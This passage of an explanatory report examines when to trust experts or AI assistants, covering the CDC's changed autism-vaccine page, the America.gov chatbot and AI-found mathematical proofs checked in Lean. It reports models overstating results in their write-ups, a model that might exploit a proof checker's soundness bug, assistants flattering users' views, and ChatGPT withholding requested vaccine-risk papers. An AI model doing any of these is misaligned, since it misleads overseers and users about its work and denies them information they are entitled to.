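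Neither Guan nor Mammen and colleagues gave the models a reasoned argument to weigh against a source's title, so their results do not show which would influence the models more. An assistant's answer could also depend on its developer's instructions about official bodies. A closer test would give models the WHO's March brief and the July letter, swap the names on them, and check whether the models' conclusions changed.

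## The CDC's web page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC, the US public health agency, told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. The health department then replaced this with the claim that nobody has ruled out a link, although autism researchers had not changed their minds. The CDC's own specialists had no part in the new wording, whereas most infection-control doctors supported the WHO when it denied that COVID-19 was airborne. AI assistants draw on both official pages and the research literature, which now conflict on this question.

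### How the page changed

The December 2024 version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* began with the finding that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". The agency summarised several studies under a large heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism".

The CDC changed the page's text on 19 November 2025. The page now says that the statement in that heading is "not an evidence-based claim" because research has not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies made the statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy".

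The old heading is still there, with an asterisk. According to the footnote, it remains because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* reports that Cassidy had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary in exchange for a promise not to erode public confidence in vaccines. Readers rarely get such a clear sign that something other than evidence decided what an official page says.

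CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that, according to CDC officials, political appointees in the health department devised the change and told an employee in the acting director's office to make it. Such changes had previously gone through the agency's specialists on developmental disabilities and immunization. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, later told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

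The department justified the change under the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, called it a "common-sense update" and said that studies had not definitively ruled out an association. The department also promised a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August 2026 Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link with vaccines.

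### What the studies can and cannot rule out

The theory that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism goes back to a fraudulent 1998 study, since retracted. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* quotes Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who says that more than 40 high-quality studies since then, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, have found no link. One of them, published in 2019, followed more than 657,000 Danish children and found no sign that the MMR vaccine raises the risk of autism.

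No study of any size can show that an effect is exactly zero. If autism is equally common among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, the largest risk ratio that the data still allow is roughly

exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of autistic children in the two groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 657,000 children receive a diagnosis and 95% are vaccinated. Then *a* is about 6,240, *b* is about 330, and the limit is 1.12. Such a study would rule out a doubling of the risk with ease, but not an increase of 5%. The complaint that studies "have not ruled out" a link is true in this sense, but it would be just as true of anything harmless.

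The new page makes a better point about vaccines other than MMR. Both versions draw on the same research, and each leaves out findings that the other includes.

| Subject | Main finding | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine | No association with autism | Included | Included, but disputed |
| Thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | Evidence favours rejecting a causal link (2004) | Included | Left out |
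| Antigens received in the first two years | Same total in children with and without autism (2013) | Included | Left out |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine | Too little evidence to accept or reject a link (2012, 2014, 2021) | Left out | Included |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Too little evidence to judge (2014) | Left out | Included |

The old page cited the Institute of Medicine's 2012 review as evidence that vaccines are very safe, without mentioning its conclusion about the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. A more careful writer would have said that large studies of MMR and thimerosal found no link to autism, that the total amount of antigens (the substances in vaccines that prompt the body to make antibodies) made no difference, and that researchers had seldom studied the other infant vaccines individually.

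That gap does not justify the new text's claim that no study supports the safety of any infant vaccine with respect to autism. The antigen study is some evidence on this question, although it compared children by how much antigen they had received rather than comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. The accusation that authorities ignored studies supporting a link also conflicts with the page's own account. According to the page, reviewers considered a study of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine and discounted it because the data came from a passive reporting system with no unvaccinated group for comparison. They also examined a study in which parents reported autism three times as often among boys given hepatitis B vaccine in their first month, and judged the evidence insufficient.

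The department's strongest objection is that the MMR studies are observational. Such studies can mislead, as they did with hormone therapy, and vaccinated and unvaccinated children may differ in other ways. The old page gives an example from Atlanta, where children with autism were slightly more likely to have received the MMR vaccine between the ages of two and three. The researchers thought this was probably because special education preschools required vaccination, so the diagnosis led to the vaccine. Bias could also hide a risk, if parents who notice early signs of autism put off vaccination. But a vaccine that doubled the risk would look harmless only if vaccinated children had half the underlying risk of unvaccinated ones. That difference would have to be nearly the same in study after study, in countries with different health systems.

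The new page applies a much lower standard to evidence for a link than to evidence against one. It cites a correlation between aluminium in vaccines and the rise in autism since the 1980s, but anything else that increased over those decades would also correlate with that rise, and researchers attribute much of it to broader definitions and better diagnosis. The page also mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines, but singles out one result from the supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. When researchers compare many conditions and birth years, a few results will look alarming by chance.

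### How specialists and readers responded

Autism researchers rejected the new text but disagreed about how much to distrust the CDC's other information. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), Maureen Durkin, who studies population health at the University of Wisconsin, said that most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. Anders Hviid, a Danish epidemiologist, thought it "prudent to be more skeptical" of the agency but noted that good people still worked there. David Mandell, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Pennsylvania, said that nobody could trust the agency's public information any longer.

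Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor of psychiatry in Oregon, said he would trust a CDC finding only if the agency had specified the analysis in advance and released all the data and code. Other specialists could then check the result without trusting whoever runs the agency. Parents cannot check it themselves, but they can find out whether independent specialists have.

John Snyder, a Massachusetts pediatrician, had relied on the CDC for 30 years and used to direct parents to its website. He now calls the agency "a completely unreputable source of information", according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026). Some pediatricians are writing their own material for worried families.

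Many parents were unsure whether vaccines cause autism even before the CDC changed its page. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that by April 2025, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccination. This is a correlation, and parents who already distrust vaccines may find the claims easier to believe.

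An experiment published in *Science* gives better evidence that the wording itself matters. Its lead author was Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the researchers divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the old CDC statement, the new one, or neither. People who read the new statement considered vaccines riskier and were less inclined to get recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less and showed more conspiratorial thinking. The effect was similar across political views.

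The survey measured attitudes and intentions, so it can't show how many parents would actually refuse a vaccine. The loss of trust in the CDC makes sense, because the new text accuses the agency of making an unsupported claim for years to keep people vaccinating. Readers have reason to distrust the CDC's past advice if they believe the accusation, and its current advice if they don't.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

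On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, an AI chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". It draws on more than 29,000 of them, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers used two commercial models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

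Limiting a chatbot to official sources is sensible for questions about passport fees, because the government sets the fees, but it is riskier for questions about autism. If the official sources are wrong, a chatbot that reports them accurately will repeat the error, and it cannot search the wider literature for a correction. The government citation will also make the answer look well supported.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and journalist Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong. Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. A test this small, with questions chosen by one doctor, can reveal errors but can't establish how often ordinary users will encounter them.

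The government's sources also contradict its leaders. On the first day, America.gov told users that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, which President Trump denies. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, reports that on 29 September the chatbot explained that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it declined the same question, saying "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still cited official price data to contradict Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Federal records come from many offices over many years, so it is hard to make them all match a new policy.

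The evidence is mixed on whether the administration silenced its own chatbot. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer that question on the morning of 30 September, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that day, Lotz was getting answers again. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested some innocent explanations. The question may be so close to what the models treat as too political that chance decides whether they answer. Gemini and Grok may also handle it differently, and the site reuses some stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation organisation, agreed that chance might explain the refusal but thought hidden rules might also be steering the chatbot toward the president's views.

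The White House said America.gov would continue to be updated to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It did not explain the refusals. Anyone can compare saved copies of the CDC page to see which sentences changed, but users cannot see a chatbot's instructions. The chatbot refused to share its instructions when Lotz asked.

### Kennedy's case for a second opinion

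On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told a summit of supporters that AI could free Americans from "medical tyranny". He said public officials would never again dominate people by telling them to trust the experts, because AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

He gave a practical reason, quoted in *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a critical article from the advocacy group Defend Public Health. A patient may have a thousand pages of medical records and six minutes with a doctor, which is too little time for the doctor to read them all but enough for an AI. This is a good argument for using AI to find a forgotten allergy or test result, and it does not depend on experts being wrong about medicine.

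Kennedy's larger claim is that AI can check the experts. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), the cancer specialist and bioethicist Zeke Emanuel replies that AI aggregates the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Emily Hilliard, a department spokesperson, said Emanuel was describing only one narrow use, and that Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their health data and make better decisions with their doctors.

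Emanuel is right about where most of the information comes from, but an assistant can still be better informed than a particular doctor. In 1995 few American ulcer patients received antibiotics, although a government panel had recommended them the year before. An assistant that repeated the panel's advice would have corrected many doctors, but only by passing on expert opinion. Its success would therefore be no reason to expect it to correct the experts it relied on.

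That would require an AI to answer correctly on questions where the experts' own writings are wrong. Past expert errors show that such questions exist, but they don't show that an AI can recognise them. Kennedy's example was that officials may say a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, while AI "may say it actually doesn't do that". An AI could well give that answer about COVID-19 vaccines, whose protection against infection is incomplete and fades, but it would have learned this from studies by medical researchers.

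His argument also counts against the page he ordered. If AI is better informed than any doctor, its answer about autism should carry great weight, and ChatGPT contradicts the CDC page. If it contradicts the page only because it has absorbed the medical establishment's errors, it cannot serve as an independent check on that establishment. Kennedy could reply that assistants are reliable about most of medicine but biased about vaccines. He would then need a way to identify that bias other than their disagreement with him.

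Being well informed doesn't guarantee good advice either. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a trial in which 1,298 British adults worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and others with a source of their choice, usually a search engine. When the researchers typed in the full scenarios, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the figures were 34% and 44%, no better than in the group without chatbots. People often left out important details, and small changes in wording led to very different advice. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but the first set of figures would still overstate how much they help patients.

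### What ordinary assistants answer about vaccines

In October 2026 a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania published an informal test of ChatGPT. In *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, Ross (2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine, cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses, and answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. ChatGPT thus relied on the CDC for the schedule but contradicted the agency's page on autism. This is roughly consistent with Durkin's view of the agency.

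The team then tried to get help with refusing vaccination. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to prepare questions or go through the evidence. It found a practice that accepts unvaccinated children. When the team asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would distinguish real side effects from retracted findings, but listed no papers. This was a failure, even if it looks like caution, because the vaccine has some real risks, such as rare seizures caused by fever, and a sceptical parent who cannot get the papers may conclude that the assistant is hiding something.

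Ross gives no score or number of questions, and the test covered one product. Its questions were also about the vaccine for which the evidence is strongest. Even the new CDC page says that two major reviews found no association between MMR and autism. A harder test would cover the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, where an accurate answer has to state that there is little direct evidence without implying a reason to suspect harm.

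*ChatGPT Accurately Handles Questions About Vaccine Hesitancy* (Solomon, 2023) describes an earlier Spanish study in which most of ChatGPT's answers about 50 common myths and warnings about vaccines were accurate, though sometimes incomplete. Most of what people had written about vaccines and autism by 2025 predates the CDC's revised page, so the revision may have little effect on what a model learns in training. It could matter more when an assistant searches the web and ranks official sites highly.

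Angela Rasmussen, a virologist quoted by POZ, predicted that the page "will be cited as evidence". An experiment described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggests that AI systems could also pick up its claims. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put fabricated papers about it online. The papers named a nonexistent university, and one stated that it was entirely made up, but the falsehood still got into AI systems. AI assistants have decades of research on vaccines and autism to draw on, but they had no competing literature on the invented disease. On a less studied subject, a misleading official page could have much more influence.

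Parents who already doubt vaccines might also get different answers because assistants tend to agree with users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about one of five topics, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems differed widely in whether they answered and whom they agreed with. On climate change, the topic most like vaccines, five of the six took the same position with every user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. This suggests that most developers can keep their assistants from telling users what they want to hear about settled science, though pressing twice puts less pressure on an assistant than weeks of conversation would.

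### Whether a company's model should contradict an agency

Developers have to decide what an AI assistant does when a government agency and the research disagree. Timoneda notes that they write rules for such choices, which OpenAI publishes as its Model Spec and Anthropic as a "constitution". Writing these rules means deciding which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose views deserve consideration. Developers can also add hidden instructions or filters after training. Companies disclose only some of these measures, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether an answer about vaccines reflects the research literature, a written rule or a filter.

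A rule that AI assistants must follow official positions would be simple, and anyone could check whether a company obeyed it. But on 19 November 2025 it would have required every assistant in the United States to change its answer about vaccines and autism because a cabinet secretary had changed the CDC's web page. In early 2020 it would have required them to deny that COVID-19 was airborne. The rule also doesn't specify which official body to follow. Many American states have stopped fully following the CDC's vaccine schedule, and an assistant used in several countries would have to give different answers about the same vaccine in each.

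There are also good reasons to worry about companies overruling governments. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review what its agencies do, but users have no comparable control over OpenAI or Google. Timoneda found that an older version of Grok accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while a newer one accommodated only conservatives. Whoever controls such a system can change what it says about politics without notice. A company's mistake could also reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and a model free to reject official advice may reject it for bad reasons, such as a fabricated paper or a user's insistence. In an emergency, people may need to follow the same instructions, even imperfect ones.

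These worries are much stronger when a model contradicts the specialists as well as the agency. An assistant that contradicts the CDC about autism only has to report what reviewers and researchers have published, and a user can look up the same reviews. To contradict the specialists too, it has to judge the evidence better than they do, and nobody has yet shown that assistants can do this reliably in medicine, where there is no proof checker. Developers could reasonably let assistants routinely side with specialists against an agency, and demand far more evidence before letting them contradict both.

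An assistant can also contradict an agency without hiding the agency's view. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, it could answer that large studies have found no link with the MMR vaccine. It could say that reviewers have found too few studies of some other infant vaccines to judge each one separately, but no good evidence that they cause autism. It could add that the CDC has disputed the old consensus statement since November 2025, and that the health secretary ordered the change without consulting the agency's specialists. A parent who prefers to trust the CDC would then know what its page says and how the change was made.

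## AI proofs that went against mathematicians' expectations

In 2026, AI models contradicted what most specialists expected on two famous mathematics problems, and the models were right both times. Mathematicians had labelled these expectations conjectures, meaning unproved statements, so anyone could see that they were educated guesses. The WHO, by contrast, wrote "FACT" in front of its 2020 denial that COVID-19 was airborne.

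The guesses still had consequences. Researchers have to judge which statements are likely to be true before they spend years trying to prove them, as Gowers (2023) explains in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Place *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how large that count can be. OpenAI (2026) explains the problem in its announcement of the result. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. It helps to rescale the grid so that the unit matches a distance that occurs between a great many of its points. The count is then about

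*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. Because log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the exponent would always sink back towards 1.

Mathematicians widely believed this for decades. Nobody had improved on the grid since 1946, and researchers had proved that a similar limit holds for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Noga Alon of Princeton, who thinks every specialist in the field had tried the problem, called the answer surprising. Erdős may have been less committed than his followers. Smithsonian magazine reports that in 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or a disproof, and later raised the prize to $500.

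In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as a straightforward query. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof gives arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3), so the true exponent is still unknown.

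Nobody could have found this by drawing points and counting, because the factor *n*^0.014 does not reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, and Erdős's grid still gives far more unit distances at that size. The model used algebraic number theory. One can describe Erdős's grid using the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points on a plane.

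An article from the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the model working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and trying known methods until one worked. That is probably part of the explanation, but the connection the model made between distant fields seems at least as important. Either way, the ideas it combined had already been published. A group of outside mathematicians who had expected the opposite answer checked the proof by reading it and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

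### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. Computing the product of two *n* × *n* matrices directly from the definition takes about *n*³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of *n* that any method can achieve, up to arbitrarily small margins. It is at least 2 because any method has to produce all *n*² entries of the product.

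Mathematicians had already been wrong once about how fast matrices can be multiplied. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), people thought for centuries that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices required about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. The same method works on larger matrices cut into four blocks, so doubling the size requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81.

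By 2024 researchers had lowered the upper bound on the exponent ω to about 2.371, and many expected it to fall to 2, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In August 2026 *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave ω = 2 as "the running conjecture". In October OpenAI published an AI proof that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November another that it is exactly 9/4. The table shows what each exponent means for *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice.

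| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations for *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The definition | 1,000 billion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | about 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Best method by 2024 | about 3 billion |
| 2.25 | The true exponent | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many expected | 0.1 billion |

The specialists were right that much faster methods existed, but wrong about how much faster they could be. Their failure to prove that the exponent was above 2 was, in hindsight, weak evidence that it equalled 2, because limits of this kind are extremely hard to prove.

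The two halves of the result need different kinds of evidence. To show that ω is at most 9/4, one only needs methods that come as close to that speed as anyone likes. Pass (2026) produced such methods independently in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026) published an explicit algorithm in an exposition of OpenAI's proof. To show that ω is at least 9/4, one must rule out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI's 111-page proof does this by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than any such network can be.

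### A counterexample that fits in a social media post

The Jacobian conjecture is about when a polynomial formula can be run backwards. If the slope of a polynomial in one variable is constant and not zero, its graph is a sloping straight line, so one can always recover the input from the output. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. If it is never zero, the formula can be reversed near each point. The conjecture, whose general form dates from 1939, is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial formula reverses the first one everywhere.

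Specialists disagreed about whether the Jacobian conjecture was true. Truong (2015) noted in *Some Approaches Toward the Jacobian Conjecture* that with more than two variables the conjecture was "not universally believed", and cited a report that most participants at a 1997 conference had voted that it was false. *Progress On The Jacobian Conjecture* (2014) mentions a work called *To Believe Or Not To Believe* by Arno van den Essen, a leading authority on the problem. The counterexample therefore settled a dispute rather than overturning a consensus. Experts had, however, made mistakes in trying to prove the conjecture. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both published proofs with subtle errors.

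In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet different points have the same output. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first part of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Nobody can tell from the output alone which point it came from, so no formula can reverse *F*.

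Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding the formula was much harder. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, which gives only 360 to adjust across the three parts of *F*. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients that all had to be zero. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the formula.

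The coincidence turned out to have a reason, as one would expect from Gowers's "no-miracle" principle. After a change of variables, *F* multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to make a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, which give three points with the same output.

The check took hours. On 20 July the mathematician Baez (2026) explained how to do it by computer and added, "A bunch of us have done it by now." Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) give the same date for their own verification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker.

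A couple of days later, according to *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), its author asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before somebody found the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open, presumably relying on text from before its training cutoff. The answer was fluent but out of date. The formula that Alpöge had obtained with a Claude model was correct, however, and a reader could check that without trusting Claude.

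### Where the experts were right

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to almost all complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to the claim that prime numbers, which thin out at a known average rate, stray from that rate by roughly as much as a random sequence would.

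Gowers reported in 2023 that most mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis was probably true but did not rule out that it was false. Computers had found no exception up to a height of about 3 × 10¹². Andrew Odlyzko had also examined 175 million zeros near height 10²⁰, where exceptions seemed more likely, and found none. He still remained agnostic because the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even those zeros might be unrepresentative. Others were more impressed by proofs of similar statements about related functions, and by proofs of several consequences of the hypothesis that did not assume it.

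On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, and it confirmed the majority view. The four problems are too few to show how often mathematicians' expectations are wrong, especially since companies choose which results to announce. But the Riemann proof shows that a correct consensus can look the same beforehand as an incorrect one. In both cases respected people held an opinion supported by partial results and a long failure to find an exception.

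Nobody can check the Riemann proof the way outside mathematicians checked the unit distance proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof only as computer code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading fifty pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish.

### What a proof checker does

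The code consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic axioms and rules of logic, while an ordinary published proof leaves out steps that experts can fill in, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A small core program, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the argument sounds.

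A checked proof can outweigh expert opinion when a model's own confidence cannot, because a good checker accepts far fewer wrong proofs. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a conjecture is false by the share of correct disproofs that pass divided by the share of wrong ones that pass. In an invented example, specialists are 95% sure that a conjecture is true, so the odds that it is false are 1 to 19. A model then writes a confident disproof. If it would do so for 95% of false conjectures and 29% of true ones, the chance that the conjecture is false rises only from 5% to about 15%. If the disproof instead passes a checker that accepts 95% of correct disproofs and one in a million wrong ones, the odds that the conjecture is false become 50,000 to 1.

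A checker's real error rate depends on how people use it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on the Xena blog eight days before the Riemann proof came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask when somebody announces that Lean has verified a theorem. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them for Alpöge's proof within a day:

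1. **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
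4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

The last step addresses a weakness in Lean, which has had a "soundness bug", a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. A model pushed to produce a proof might exploit such a fault. Two of the other checkers come with a proof, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept an invalid one. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

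### What people still have to check

The checkers are independent, but they all work from the same formal statement. If that statement were wrong, they would all approve a proof of the wrong thing, just as the same error in the viscosity of air affected every one of Millikan's oil-drop measurements. Such errors can be easy to miss. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The theorem is true because no such primes exist, but it is worthless, and a person has to notice that.

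The statement for the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had studied it before anyone had a proof, so a mistake in it is very unlikely. AI-written code for a less famous problem deserves more suspicion. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard wrote, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but that in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw the paper and the code together could easily have assumed that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture.

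The matrix multiplication proof has a much smaller gap of this kind. The formal version covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the paper's theorem also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers. The difference therefore hardly matters, but it took a person who knew the subject to point that out.

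Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". For most people he is right. They have not run the code and could not judge the statement, so they depend on people who have done both, as Hardwig said people always must. But the chain of trust is short, and they have to believe only two modest claims: that certain programs gave a certain output, and that a few lines of code mean what number theorists take them to mean. Anyone who doubts the first claim can run the programs, and people can accept both claims without having an opinion about whether Claude is good at mathematics.

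Checking a result does not explain why it holds. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, as saying that one can check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao and others supplied much of that explanation within days, but an explanation for the Riemann hypothesis may take years.

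### Work without such a check

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. Seven months later Bloom contributed to the companion paper on the unit distance result. Both OpenAI announcements sounded impressive, but mathematicians had examined the unit distance proof before the company published it.

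The 722 papers are another reason for caution. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Proofs by humans can also contain errors. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis online on the day Alpöge released his. According to Torres, readers using AI models found apparent problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

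Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Epoch could tell because it could measure the improvement, but a reader with only the write-ups would have overrated the methods.

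In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks from its own staff's work. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model whether its report is good is a poor substitute for checking it.

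A model can surpass expert opinion, as the results on unit distances and matrix multiplication show. A particular answer is worth believing when it has passed a test that a wrong answer would almost certainly have failed. A well-written argument is not such a test, because the same models write well when they are wrong. Users can test some everyday answers quickly, by running a piece of code or putting the solution back into an equation. For a claim that a drug prevents heart attacks, the nearest equivalent is a randomised trial, which takes years and needs thousands of volunteers.

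## How often experts and AI assistants are wrong

Researchers have run enough randomised trials of established treatments to count how often doctors were wrong about them. Famous errors don't show how often experts are wrong, because they are a selected sample. Historians study the rejection of continental drift because the experts were wrong, while doctors' correct belief over the past century that insulin treats diabetes draws less of this attention.

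### Trials of established treatments

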